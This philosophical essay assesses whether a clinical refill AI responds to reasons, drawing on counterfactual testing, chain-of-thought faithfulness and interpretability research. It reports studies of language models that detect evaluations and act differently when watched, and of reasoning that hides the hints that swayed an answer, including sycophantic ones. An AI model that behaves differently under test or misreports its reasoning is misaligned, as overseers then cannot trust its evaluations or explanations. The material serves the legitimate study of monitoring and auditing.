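- *R* contains every *a* that would be a sufficient reason to refuse this patient.

*D* is a fact about the policy, and *R* is a judgement about medicine and morality. The absent reasons that moved the system should be in both sets. In the table, we suppose that the system refuses patients with very long surnames.

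| Missing from the record | In *R*? | In *D*? | Role in the approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| An allergy to the drug | Yes | Yes | An absent reason that moved the system |
| A duplicate prescription | Yes | No | An absent reason that played no part |
| A surname of more than 20 letters | No | Yes | Perhaps a cause, but not a reason |
| A new home address | No | No | None |

A learned policy is most likely to differ from a pharmacist in the third row, because training can leave it sensitive to many things that aren't reasons. A system with a very large *D* might look very responsive, since so many changes would make it refuse, and still respond to hardly any reasons.

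Being in both sets isn't quite enough either, because Sartorio requires the absence to cause the act in the right way. Suppose the system refuses whenever the allergy field contains any text, even "none known". It will refuse allergic patients, but it approves in response to an empty field, not to the absence of allergies. Almost any added word will also change the model's scores slightly. If the system would still have approved the refill with the word added, the word's absence affected how it reached the approval but arguably didn't cause the approval. Similarly, Sartorio says that switching a train to another track that leads to the same station determines its route but doesn't cause it to arrive.

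*R* can't be a fixed list, because whether a reason is sufficient depends on the rest of the record. Asking for a refill two weeks early may be a sufficient reason to refuse one patient but not another who is about to go abroad for a month. The assessor has to decide what belongs in *R* for each patient, because nothing in the policy can determine it.

That leaves the question of how wide the range has to be. The refill system responds to 8 of the 11 absent reasons on the clinic's list, but this number means little by itself because the list treats all interacting medicines as one reason, and a pharmacist could have listed a hundred separately. A language model can also recognize the same allergy in many wordings. If we counted each wording as a separate reason, a system that understood only allergies would seem to have an enormous range.

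Sartorio doesn't give a number. Her remark that addicts may respond to the absence of emergencies to a lesser extent suggests that the range is a matter of degree, and in her reply to Clarke she adds that the causes must form an understandable pattern. It seems best to judge the range by how many different kinds of danger it covers and whether it extends to dangers that nobody listed. The refill system does fairly well on variety, since it responds to the absence of allergies, pregnancy, liver disease and excessive doses, among other things. The two warnings it registers but ignores, old blood tests and an early request, are signs that something might be wrong rather than dangers in themselves, so a person could understand the pattern in its failures.

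The appropriate range also depends on what the system is doing. There are few sufficient reasons to refuse someone a vitamin tablet, but many to refuse them a powerful painkiller. The same system could therefore meet Sartorio's condition when approving one drug and fail it when approving another.

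## Finding by experiment which absent reasons mattered

An assessor can find out whether an absence moved the refill system by filling it in. If the system approved this patient but would have refused her with liver disease on her record, that is evidence that the lack of liver disease helped bring about the approval. The test has four steps:

1. Replay the recorded request and confirm that the system approves it again.
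2. List the reasons to test before running anything else.
3. Add one reason to the record, run the system, and take that reason out before adding the next.
4. Compare each output with the original approval.

The list has to come before the tests because almost any policy has some inputs that change its output. A tester who started by looking for those inputs might discover that long surnames lead to refusals, and then invent a medical reason for it. It also helps to list a few changes that shouldn't matter, such as a new home address, because a system that refuses after any edit isn't responding to danger.

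Medical researchers already run tests like this. *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (2026) describes a test that adds exactly one phrase to a patient's description, for example that the patient is uninsured or needs an interpreter, while the symptoms and vital signs stay the same. Ideally, the model's answer doesn't change in that test, whereas a good refill system should change its answer for every real danger.

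*Is a 9B Decision Foundation Model Needed for Symptom-to-Disease Classification?* (2026) takes the opposite approach, removing one clause at a time from a description of symptoms. Removal is the right test for reasons that are present. Sartorio's condition may require some of those reasons too, so a thorough assessor would also delete any mention of the illness that the drug treats. If the system still approved, the patient's need for the drug wasn't why it approved.

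### What an exact replay leaves open

With a deterministic system, any difference between the two outputs must come from the edit. But one edited run per reason is not enough, because an edit always changes more than one thing. Typing "allergic to this drug" into the record adds a fact about the patient, but it also adds the word "allergic", fills a blank field and makes the record longer. The assessor can't tell from the replay which of these changes led to the refusal.

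Yang, Levy and colleagues call such an edit a "compound treatment" in *Compared to What?* (2026). When they swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, the language model DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer 14.9% of the time. When they instead paraphrased a sentence and left the gender alone, it changed its answer 14.1% of the time. The difference was not statistically significant, so the gender swap gave no evidence that the model was especially sensitive to gender.

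Yang and colleagues also reanalysed an earlier study that had found medical models sensitive to patients' gender and to writing style. When they used paraphrases as the baseline, only 5 of 120 tests reached significance. But with the same baseline, they still found a clear gender bias when models guessed people's occupations from short biographies.

In medicine, a clinician has to decide which rewordings are harmless. *Sense and Sensitivity* (2026) describes a benchmark that kept only the rewritten cases for which clinicians thought the right recommendation was unchanged. On one set of these cases, a Qwen model's accuracy still fell from 78.5% to 67.1% when the description used colourful language.

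The additions also need checking. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested whether six language models could make a small, medically plausible edit to a case that would shift the correct answer to a specified alternative. Only 228 of 900 attempts were valid. In more than half of the failures, the edit was plausible but did not change the correct answer. If a language model writes the additions to the refill record, a pharmacist should confirm that each one is a sufficient reason to refuse.

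### Reading the decision before the rule

The clinic has marked this patient urgent, so its forced-approval rule turns any refusal into an approval. The log records the model's own decision before the rule acts on it. When a tester adds the 11 absent reasons, that decision changes to a refusal for 8 of them, but the pharmacy receives an approval for all 11. A tester who checked only what reaches the pharmacy could wrongly conclude that the system ignores every danger.

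On Sartorio's view, the first set of results was bound to be uninformative, because the procedure detects whether an output depends on an absence, and an absence can be a cause even when a backup removes that dependence. The tester therefore has to look at a point before the backup can act. Fischer and Ravizza reach the same conclusion differently, by asking what the actual mechanism would do without the backup.

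This works because the rule runs after the model has finished. Suppose the clinic had instead written "always approve urgent patients" in the model's instructions. The assessor would then have no earlier decision to read, and deleting the instruction would change the input that produced the approval. The experiment couldn't show whether the instruction was a backup or part of what led the system to approve, so the assessor would have to decide.

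With the rule removed, the tester can vary how and where each reason appears in the record. The table gives the model's own decisions.

| Reason | Reported in the structured record | Ruled out in the structured record | Reported in the free-text note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pregnancy | Refuse | Approve | Refuse |
| Doctor's instruction to stop | Refuse | Approve | Refuse |
| Liver disease, misuse, earlier bad reaction, interacting medicine, excessive dose | Refuse | Approve | Approve |
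| Allergy to the drug | Refuse | Refuse in 8 of 10 wordings | Approve |
| Old blood tests, early request, duplicate prescription | Approve | Not tested | Approve |
| Kidney failure | Refuse | Approve | Approve (the original record) |

### The word or the allergy

The tester takes the eight reasons that changed the model's decision and writes each in ten wordings, along with ten records that rule it out, such as "no known allergies" or "patient denies any drug allergy". For seven of the reasons, the model refuses when the record states the danger and approves when the record rules it out. For the eighth, an allergy, it refuses in all ten cases where the record states one and in eight of the ten where the record rules one out.

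The model seems to be reacting to any mention of allergies. A cautious system might do the same, but it would be more suspicious of a blank allergy field than of a denial, and the model approved this patient with the field blank. If a nurse had typed "none known", the model would probably have refused the refill, and the patient would have escaped harm because of the model's mistake about allergies.

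On Sartorio's account, the absence of the word "allergy" helped to cause the approval, but it is not the absence of a reason, so the number of absent reasons that influenced the system falls from 8 to 7. Fischer and Ravizza would also discount the refusals, so the number of reasons recognised falls from 10 to 9 and the number acted on from 8 to 7. The model is probably still moderately responsive to reasons, but a tester who had tried only one wording would have overestimated its responsiveness on both theories.

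Recent models can do much better. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026) reports a similar check on Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which chose between two options in clinical cases. The researchers reworded the phrase that expressed a value, such as the patient's preference for one treatment, in ten ways that replaced between 20% and 100% of the words. Heavier rewording made almost no difference to how often the models changed their choice (the correlation was 0.046). When the researchers reversed the value, so that the patient preferred the other treatment, the models changed their choice much more often. DeepSeek-R1's sensitivity to paraphrase was measured on a different task, and neither result predicts what a particular refill system will do, so the clinic has to run the check on its own system with its own records.

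### Where the warning sits

So far, the tester has made every addition in the structured part of the record. But the nurse recorded the kidney failure in the free-text note, so the tester now puts each of the 11 reasons there. Only two, pregnancy and the doctor's instruction to stop, change the model's decision.

Next, the tester moves the kidney warning from the note to the test results, and the model refuses. This move combines a deletion and an addition, so the tester also tries each separately. If the tester only deletes the warning from the note, the model still approves. If the tester leaves the note alone and adds an abnormal kidney result to the structured record, the model refuses. It doesn't refuse when the result in that field is normal, so it isn't just reacting to the word "kidney".

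The model can recognise the kidney failure in at least one version of the record, so it meets the condition that Todd and Tognazzini would add to Fischer and Ravizza's theory. Its mistakes also form an understandable pattern, because it reads the form and mostly ignores the note, as many busy people do.

The pattern is understandable, but that doesn't make it good enough. The warning of kidney failure was in the note, and the system acts on very little that it finds there, which is a reason to doubt that it could have recognised the kidney failure from the note.

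Sartorio could count the lack of a kidney entry in the test results among the causes of the approval. Whether a reason was also absent depends on whether reasons are facts about the patient or only the information the system can take in.

The same choice affects the seven absences that survived the other checks. Whether the system was responding to the fact that the patient has no liver disease depends on what it would have done if she had it, and that depends on where the clinic's staff would have written it down. In a clinic that always fills in the form, the model would have refused her, but in one where half the diagnoses end up in the notes, it might well have approved. So two clinics could run the same model on the same record, with identical computations, and the model would count as sensitive to different facts in each. That is awkward for a theory on which freedom depends only on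 actual causes. Sartorio would do better to count the absence of a diagnosis from the record, rather than the absence of the disease, so that the clinics' filing habits don't affect the answer.

Counted that way, the system would respond to a reasonably wide range of the absent dangers if they appeared in the form, but only to a narrow range if they appeared in the note. It is hard to call that narrow range "appropriately wide" for a system whose job includes reading notes.

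Adding reasons one at a time can also miss those that change the decision only in combination. Adding either old blood tests or an early request leaves the approval unchanged, but adding both might lead to a refusal. Eleven reasons form 55 pairs and 2,036 combinations of two or more. A computer could test them all, but a pharmacist would still have to say which combinations are sufficient reasons to refuse.

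### Could the system tell that it was a test?

People may behave unusually well when they know an examiner is watching, and language models can often tell tests from ordinary use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models 746 transcripts and asked which came from evaluations and which from real use. They scored each model by how often it would rank a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one, so guessing gives 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89.

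These scores measure an ability, and a model might have it without acting on it. To test behaviour, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, gave a small DeepSeek model 2,587 pairs of matching requests. It refused outright 16.5% of those that presented the task as real and 10.7% of those that presented it as hypothetical. In another experiment, 35 models complied with harmful requests 18.0% of the time on average. Telling the models that the situation was real lowered this to 12.2%, and telling them that a grader would assess the answer lowered it to 13.2%.

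Some of what looks like test detection is just sensitivity to formatting. One Gemma model scored 0.676 at distinguishing tests from real conversations, but only 0.508 when Nayan and colleagues used material in which test-style formatting could no longer be used to tell them apart.

We can't rely on a model to mention that it suspects a test. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, studied six open models whose internal activity differed between test prompts and ordinary ones. On prompts from an honesty test, at least 93.9% of each model's answers contained no sign that it had noticed the test. A model can also mention being tested too often. The paper describes an outside evaluator that declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model made such remarks so frequently that the results would have been unreliable.

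Determinism helps more here than it does with wording, because the model can't distinguish a replay from the original request if the replayed input is complete and identical. But the edited records are different inputs, and one might look fake, for example if it describes a pregnant patient whose other entries make pregnancy impossible. If the model refused, that would still be a fact about its policy, since it would refuse the same record in ordinary use. But the record's oddness, rather than the pregnancy, might have caused the refusal.

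Test detection is therefore another version of the compound edit. The tester can reduce the problem by copying the wording of real patients' records and by making equally odd edits that mention no danger. The problem is harder to reduce when the agent uses tools, because it may discover that the pharmacy it is contacting doesn't exist.

### From behaviour to goals

All these experiments test what the system responds to. An assessor will often also want to know what it was trying to achieve, because a mistake made while trying to protect a patient seems different from indifference to her. Behavioural evidence alone cannot settle what the system was trying to achieve, however much of it there is.

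Inverse reinforcement learning means trying to infer an agent's reward function, the quantity it is trying to maximise, from its behaviour. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) found that many reward functions fit any given policy, even assuming that the agent acts optimally. In the extreme case, a reward of zero for everything makes every policy optimal. In the refill case, a system that maximises patients' health and one that maximises agreement with past pharmacists might make the same decisions on every record in the clinic.

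More varied observations can sometimes help. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch studied a class of problems in which the agent also gains something by keeping its choices partly random. They proved that observing the agent pursue the same reward in sufficiently different environments resolves the ambiguity. Their proof still assumes that the agent is good at pursuing its reward.

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) drop that assumption. They describe an agent as a reward function *R* together with a planner *p*, which turns a reward function into a policy. The observer sees only the policy π, so every pair (*p*, *R*) with *p*(*R*) = π fits the observations perfectly.

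Three such pairs are easy to build for the refill system. Let *R*π(*x*, *a*) be 1 if the system takes action *a* on record *x*, and 0 otherwise. On this patient's record, *R*π is 1 for approving and 0 for refusing.

- **A system that wants what it does.** The planner picks the action with the highest reward, and the reward function is *R*π. Since 1 is greater than 0, it approves.
- **A system that always defeats itself.** The planner picks the action with the lowest reward, and the reward function is −*R*π. Approving now gets −1 and refusing gets 0, so it approves.
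- **A system that wants nothing.** The reward is 0 for every action, and the planner outputs π whatever the reward is.

The same reasoning applies to every other record, so all three agree with the refill system on every possible input. Neither adding more reasons nor testing every possible record would rule out any of them.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that choosing the simplest explanation doesn't solve this problem. Given code for π, each of the three pairs takes only a few more lines, so they are about as simple as an explanation of π could be. A sensible pair, which describes what the agent wants and how it goes wrong, is likely to be more complicated. There is also another pair of similar complexity to the sensible one, but with the opposite goals. These claims depend on measuring simplicity with a "reasonable" programming language, and Armstrong and Mindermann call some of their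 results semi-formal. They conclude that an observer needs normative assumptions about what the agent wants or how it reasons, and can't get these from observation alone. People make such assumptions about one another all the time, and mostly agree on them.

The results in the table fit two explanations that a clinic might really argue about. One is that the refill system aims to protect patients but is bad at reading notes. The other is that it aims to approve whenever the form contains no warning, and does this perfectly. The system made a mistake about this patient only if the first explanation is right, since under the second it did exactly what it was aiming to do.

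This matters less for Sartorio's question than for blame. Sartorio's question here is whether the absence of liver disease helped cause the approval, and the answer can be the same on either explanation. The theorem also covers only behaviour, so evidence from inside the model might still favour one explanation.

### Formal tests for reasons and intentions

Some researchers have tried to define agency and intention so that experiments can detect them. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) starts from Dennett's idea that agents are systems moved by reasons. It defines an agent, roughly, as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world differently.

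In their example, a mouse stands between two squares. Cheese is in the right square with probability 0.9 and in the left with probability 0.1. The floor is icy, so the mouse goes where it chose with probability 0.75 and slips the other way with probability 0.25. Its chance of getting the cheese is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70 if it chooses right, and 0.30 if it chooses left. If we swap the cheese probabilities, and the mouse learns of the change and chooses left instead, then the location of the cheese was one of its reasons for choosing right.

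Kenton and colleagues find such connections by varying one part of the system while holding the rest fixed. They can also separate what the agent values from what it uses to get it. If the mouse's position no longer affects whether it gets cheese, the mouse stops adapting to the ice, which shows that it cared about its position only as a way to get the cheese.

The 11 additions are a different kind of experiment because they change the situation in which the refill system decides, but not what approving or refusing leads to. A frozen policy can respond to all 11 and still fail this definition. Kenton and colleagues say that, by their account, a learned policy generally isn't an agent because it can't adapt after training, but the training process that produced it is an agent. On that view, the reasons belong to the training process, and it would be odd to hold a training run responsible for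 one patient's refill.

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) criticises the definition for depending on how the researcher draws the model. Two descriptions of essentially the same situation can give opposite verdicts if only one includes variables for the mechanisms. The paper proposes a continuous measure of goal-directedness instead of a yes-or-no test.

A language model can adapt without retraining if the text it receives describes the change. In *The Reasons that Agents Act*, Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) use this to test for intention. Informally, an agent intended an outcome if another action would have been just as good for the agent, had that action been guaranteed to cause the same outcome. Suppose Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. He would no longer want to start the fire if he were going to get the money anyway,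 so he intended to get the money. He would still want to start the fire if Alice's car were going to be destroyed anyway, so he didn't intend to destroy the car.

Some people act for several reasons, none of which would be enough alone. Alice, for example, gives to charity to help people, to look good and to save tax. Guaranteeing one of these benefits whether or not she gives might not change her decision, so Ward and colleagues look for the smallest set of outcomes that would change it if guaranteed.

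They also give a version that needs no access to the agent's beliefs or goals. Let *M* be a causal model of the situation, and let Γ be a function that gives the agent's policy for each version of *M*. Leaving out the details about smallest sets and particular circumstances, the agent intended the outcome *O* if

Γ(*M*) ≠ Γ(*M* with *O* guaranteed).

The agent changes its behaviour once the outcome is certain. In one demonstration, a user told GPT-4, a model from 2023, that they might be having a heart attack and asked whether to chew an aspirin. GPT-4 told them to call for help and not to treat themselves. When the researchers added that an ambulance was already on the way, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin. The researchers take this as evidence that GPT-4 had intended to get the user medical help.

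The behavioural test can give wrong results. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Applied mechanically, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make the explosive, since it stopped once the user had that knowledge. More likely, the edit again changed more than one thing: GPT-4 also learned from the extra sentence what the text was about, or gave more weight to avoiding harm because of it.

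Ward and colleagues prove that, under two conditions, the behavioural test agrees with their definition based on the agent's own beliefs and goals. The agent must choose optimally under every intervention, and it must change its policy only for a strictly better result. They argue that GPT-4 comes close enough to the first condition for the test to be useful, but acknowledge that how far language models satisfy it is unclear.

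The refill system shows why this assumption matters. Suppose the assessor wants to know whether it approved the request so that the patient would get her drug. The assessor tests this by making sure she would get it anyway, for example by adding that another clinic has already sent her the same prescription. The system still approves, but that doesn't show that getting her the drug was no part of its aim. The added fact is a duplicate prescription, the one reason on the list that nothing in the model registers, so the system would approve whether or not it had that aim.

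## Checking what the system says and what its internal states show

The replays are consistent with two explanations of the approval. The refill system may aim to protect patients but read notes badly, or it may aim to approve whenever the form contains no warning. We can ask the system why it approved the refill, as we would ask a pharmacist, and anyone with access to its weights can also examine the computation that produced the approval.

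Suppose the system writes a line of reasoning before each decision, and the clinic logs it. For this patient, it wrote, "Stable patient, dose within limit, no allergies recorded." Then it approved the refill.

### How much reaches the written reasoning

Researchers call such text a chain of thought. It can affect the decision, because the model takes the text so far as input when it selects each new token. But the network does a great deal of computation between tokens, and none of it has to appear in the text. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) defines an explanation as faithful if it accurately represents the model's reasoning. An explanation is plausible if it convinces people, and a model that has learned from human writing can produce plausible explanations whether or not they are faithful.

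Many tests of faithfulness plant a hint:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a different answer, such as a remark that a professor favours B.
3. Keep the cases in which the model switches to the hinted answer.
4. Count how often the reasoning in those cases acknowledges the hint.

This is a single-change test like the ones the clinic ran, except that the researchers also check whether the model mentions the change. Miles Turpin and colleagues introduced the approach in 2023. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) recounts that they added biasing features to prompts, such as an answer attributed to an authority figure. These features systematically influenced the models' answers, but the models' explanations never mentioned them.

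Newer "reasoning models" are trained to reason at length before they answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues, working with Anthropic, tried six kinds of hint on two of these models. According to Young, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of the cases where one had influenced it, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in 39%. Unfaithful reasoning, which left out the hint, tended to be longer than faithful reasoning, so an assessor shouldn't assume that longer reasoning is more faithful.

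Young then gave the same six kinds of hint to 12 models with publicly available weights, using 498 questions. The rate of acknowledgement ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across models, and a model's family and training predicted its rate better than its size did. When Young classified the same 10,276 cases by three methods, the overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. The clinic therefore can't tell from any single figure in these experiments how faithful its own system is.

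Whether the log keeps the model's reasoning or only its final answers also matters. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) compares the two in 10,506 cases where a hint had influenced a model. In 55.4% of them the hint came up in the reasoning but not in the answer, and in 11.8% it came up in neither. A clinic that saved only the answers would lose most of the evidence of a hint's influence. These counts rely on keywords, though, and a text can mention a hint without stating that the model followed it.

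Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) used a stricter standard in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*. They gave 15 models information about a user's preferences, such as political views, and asked for an opinion. When the answer matched the user's preference, they checked whether the reasoning recorded a decision to tailor it. All 15 models recorded such a decision less often, by 8 to 77 percentage points, when the information came through a tool than when the same text was in the user's message. The models also recorded it less often when they had to infer the preference from raw material such as emails.

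The refill system receives its records through a tool, and the nurse's note is raw material. These results concern opinions and may not carry over to medical decisions, but if they do, the system's reasoning will leave out more than a chatbot's would. A doctor's confident remark in the request could also influence the system without being acknowledged in its reasoning. In *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026), models followed hints that appealed to pleasing the user 45.5% of the time, more often than any other kind, and acknowledged them only 43.6% of the time. The clinic cannot assume that newer models will be easier to check, since OpenAI said in September 2026 that its newest model's reasoning had become harder to monitor.

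### Asking what would have changed the decision

Hint experiments test whether a model mentions something that was present. Reasons that consist in something's absence are harder to test this way, because nobody lists everything that isn't the case. The refill system's line of reasoning mentions the absence of an excessive dose and of an allergy. The replays confirmed that the absence of an excessive dose mattered. They also showed that the model usually refuses when the record merely mentions allergies, so its remark about allergies is misleading. The reasoning omits six other absences that mattered, including the absence of pregnancy and of liver disease.

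Leaving them out isn't necessarily a fault. Ann, the prudent driver, wouldn't mention fire engines if we asked why she kept going, and on Sartorio's account she can act on their absence without recognising it. A longer list wouldn't help much. The system could add "no duplicate prescription", which would be true and look thorough, even though a duplicate wouldn't have changed its decision.

Asking the system what would have changed its decision is more useful, because the assessor can check the answer with a replay. The assessor should ask only after the decision, using a copy of the log. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) warns that asking for an explanation in the prompt can make a model's predictions worse. Such a request also changes the input to a deterministic policy. The paper also warns against relying on a single explanation, because a model may explain the same decision differently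 on another run. An exact replay removes this variation, but the explanation might still change if the question is reworded.

In the table, the refill system predicts its own decisions, and a pharmacist who has never used the system guesses what it would do.

| Change to the structured record | System's prediction | Pharmacist's guess | Replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| An allergy, pregnancy or one of six other dangers | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
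| Old blood tests, an early request or a duplicate prescription | Refuse | Refuse | Approve |
| A statement that the patient has no allergies | Approve | Approve | Refuse in 8 of 10 wordings |

The system is right about the first row, but so is the pharmacist, because general knowledge of medicine is enough to get it right. In the other two rows, the system departs from good practice but describes what a good pharmacist would do instead of what it does. An assessor who checked only the first row would have overestimated how well the system knows its own policy.

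Real models make mistakes about this too. In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) used prediction tasks with so few features that they could run a model on every possible input and find the smallest change that would reverse each decision. When they asked for any change that would reverse a decision, the models usually gave one that worked but was far larger than necessary. OpenAI's o3, asked what would put a house above $1.5 million, chose the largest possible value for every feature in 46% of cases. When the researchers asked for the smallest change instead, the models usually suggested one that was too small. On a task about people's incomes, the share of suggestions that worked fell from 97% to 36%.

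Some of these models are now old, and larger models seem to do better. Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, asked ten models to edit a text so that their own classification of it would change. The share of edits that worked was about 12 percentage points higher for each doubling in model size. Asking a model to state its rationale first made its edits match the evidence that people had marked as important more closely, but also made them less likely to change the model's decision. The explanations therefore looked better to a human reader but described the model less accurately.

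A system's explanation can still be useful without being completely accurate. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether explanations from 18 models helped other models predict the explaining model's answers on similar inputs. It used 7,000 pairs of cases, such as two descriptions of heart patients that differed in one or two features. The explanations eliminated between 11% and 37% of the prediction errors, depending on the model. They also helped more than explanations of the same answers written by other models, including stronger ones.

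But between 5% and 15% of the explanations led every predictor to the wrong answer. For instance, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car hit four men and swerving into four women. It chose not to swerve, citing the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it swerved.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues conclude that models have some privileged access, meaning information about themselves that an outside observer lacks. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) found no evidence of it. The researchers collected unexpected behaviour from real prompts and looked for edits that would remove it. In one case, the model Gemma misdescribed a function called randomNum in 26 of 30 answers. When the researchers renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in 1 of 30.

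Karvonen and colleagues then trained models to predict whether such edits would change their own behaviour. The models improved a lot and did about as well as Claude Opus 4.8, a stronger model that had only read the transcript. But when two small models were each trained on data about the other, each predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other predicted its own.

The two studies may be compatible, because they tested different models and tasks, and an ordinary explanation could carry information that a yes-or-no prediction doesn't. A model's explanations might also do better than an outsider's simply because the same weights produce both the explanation and the decision, so both reflect the same habits. Either way, a good score before an update doesn't guarantee one afterwards. *Introspective Coupling* (2026) reports experiments that trained a small model to explain itself. The explanations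 kept up with changes in the model's behaviour only if about 70% or more of the training examples matched its current behaviour.

### People make up explanations too

It would be unfair to hold the refill system to a standard that people fail. In a 1977 paper, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described asking shoppers which of four identical pairs of stockings was the best. Shoppers preferred the pair on the far right to the pair on the far left by almost four to one. None of them mentioned position when explaining their choice, and when the researchers suggested it, nearly all denied that it had mattered.

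Psychologists call this confabulation, which means giving a false explanation without intending to deceive. Nisbett and Wilson thought that people often explain their behaviour by working out what would plausibly have caused it. Their evidence was that people's reports of what had influenced them often closely matched the guesses of outsiders who had only heard the situation described. In the table above, the refill system's predictions likewise match the pharmacist's guesses.

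We don't excuse people from responsibility just because they sometimes misreport their reasons. A shopper who can't explain her choice of stockings still chose them, and a pharmacist might refuse a prescription for a good reason and then cite a different one. So the refill system may still have had reasons even if its explanation is unfaithful, but we need other evidence of what they were. That evidence is easier to get for a system than for a person if we can replay the system's decisions and change its internal states.

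### Present, used and reportable

As a network processes a record, each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. A probe is a simple classifier that tries to read a particular fact from them. To build one for kidney failure, an assessor would:

1. Run the model on many records, some of which mention kidney failure, and save the activations from one layer.
2. Train the probe to tell the two kinds of record apart.
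3. Test it on new records.

If **h** is the list of activations, a typical probe calculates **w**·**h** + *b* and reports kidney failure when the result is above zero. Training sets the weights **w** and the constant *b*.

A successful probe shows that the information is present, but Millière and Buckner (2026) point out in *The Philosophy of Language Models* that it doesn't show the model relies on it. To find out, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the output changes. For example, when they erased information about whether a noun was singular or plural, models got worse at making verbs agree with nouns.

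A probe would very likely detect the kidney failure while the refill model processed the nurse's note, because the note mentions it explicitly. It still makes more sense to say that the system missed the kidney failure because the information never reached the part of the computation that chose between approving and refusing. If "registering" a reason required only that a probe could detect it, the system could hardly have missed the kidney failure.

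The assessor can test this by running the model on the original record and on the version it refuses, which has an abnormal kidney result in the structured part. The assessor then copies activations from the second run into the first, just before the decision. If this makes the model refuse, the model can use the information once it arrives. The assessor could then work backwards to find where the information from the note got lost.

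Similar experiments can distinguish a reason that the model detected but didn't act on from one it never detected. If erasing the information about old blood tests lowers the score for "refuse", that information was raising the score, but not enough to produce a refusal. For the duplicate prescription, the assessor may find no information to erase. That is weaker evidence, because the information might be there in a form that a simple probe can't read.

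#### Tracing one decision

Attribution graphs, which Anthropic researchers introduced in 2025, are meant to trace the whole route from one input to its output. The researchers replace parts of the network with a substitute whose units, called features, tend to respond to recognisable things, such as a mention of kidneys. They run the input through this version, list the active features, and calculate how much each one contributes to later features and to the output. Then they remove the weakest connections to make the graph readable. Because the graph describes the substitute, they check it by suppressing features in the original model and seeing whether its output changes as the graph implies.

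*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) used this method to study how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One path estimated the sum, while another worked out its last digit. When asked how it had got the answer, the model described carrying the one, as people learn to do at school.

An attribution graph includes only active features, which is a serious limitation when assessing absent reasons. Suppose the refill model has a feature for liver disease that is inactive for this patient. The graph leaves it out, even though on Sartorio's account the absence of liver disease helped cause the approval. To see that feature's influence, the assessor would need a second graph for a record with liver disease added. So the assessor would still need the replays, even with a complete map of the active computation.

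Tools that only read activations have a similar weakness. Karvonen and colleagues gave an AI agent three such tools, including one that describes activations in ordinary language, and asked it to predict whether an edit would change a model's behaviour. None of the tools improved its predictions. The descriptions usually mentioned both the prompt feature and the behaviour, but almost never mentioned that one caused the other. The researchers didn't let the agent change activations, so the result doesn't count against methods that change them.

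#### What a model can report about itself

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Anthropic researcher Lindsey (2026) tested whether models can detect changes to their own activations. Lindsey recorded the activation pattern a model produces for a concept, such as dust, and added it while the model was doing something else. Lindsey told the model that a "thought" might be injected and asked whether it detected one. With the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20% of the time. In 100 trials without an injection, it never reported one. In the successful trials, it reported the injection before writing the word for the concept, so it couldn't have inferred the concept from its own text.

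For Lindsey, a report counts as introspection only if it meets four conditions:

- It is accurate.
- It depends on the internal state that it describes.
- The model didn't work it out by reading its own output.
- The model represents the fact that it is in that state before reporting it.

Lindsey has only indirect evidence for the last condition, and says that other details in the models' reports may be made up. The third condition is stricter than an assessor needs. If the refill system read its own log and correctly reported that it tends to ignore notes, this wouldn't be introspection, but the clinic would still want to know.

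In a related experiment, Lindsey put an out-of-place word, "bread", into a model's answer and asked whether the model had meant to say it. The model called it an accident. But when Lindsey also inserted the pattern for bread into the activations from before the answer, the model accepted the word as intentional. Its report did depend on an earlier internal state, as we would want, but the model hadn't formed that state itself. So even a grounded claim to have intended something can be mistaken.

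Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for the representations that a model can put into words. Their method, the Jacobian lens, measures how a small change in the activations at one layer affects the final layer, at the same point or later in the text. They average this effect over 1,000 prompts to get a matrix *J* for each layer. Multiplying the activations by *J* and turning the result into word scores in the usual way gives a list of words that the current state tends to make the model say.

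When the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport, "soccer" appeared in this list just before the model named it. Replacing the pattern for soccer with the one for rugby made the model say "rugby". The researchers then split the representations of concepts into the part their method could read and the rest. The readable part accounted for only 6–7% of the variation. Swapping the readable part put the new concept among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for swapping the rest.

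These readable patterns also take part in reasoning. Anthropic's summary of the work, *A global workspace in language models* (2026), describes asking Claude how many legs the animal that spins webs has. "Spider" appeared inside the model but not in its answer, and replacing it with "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6.

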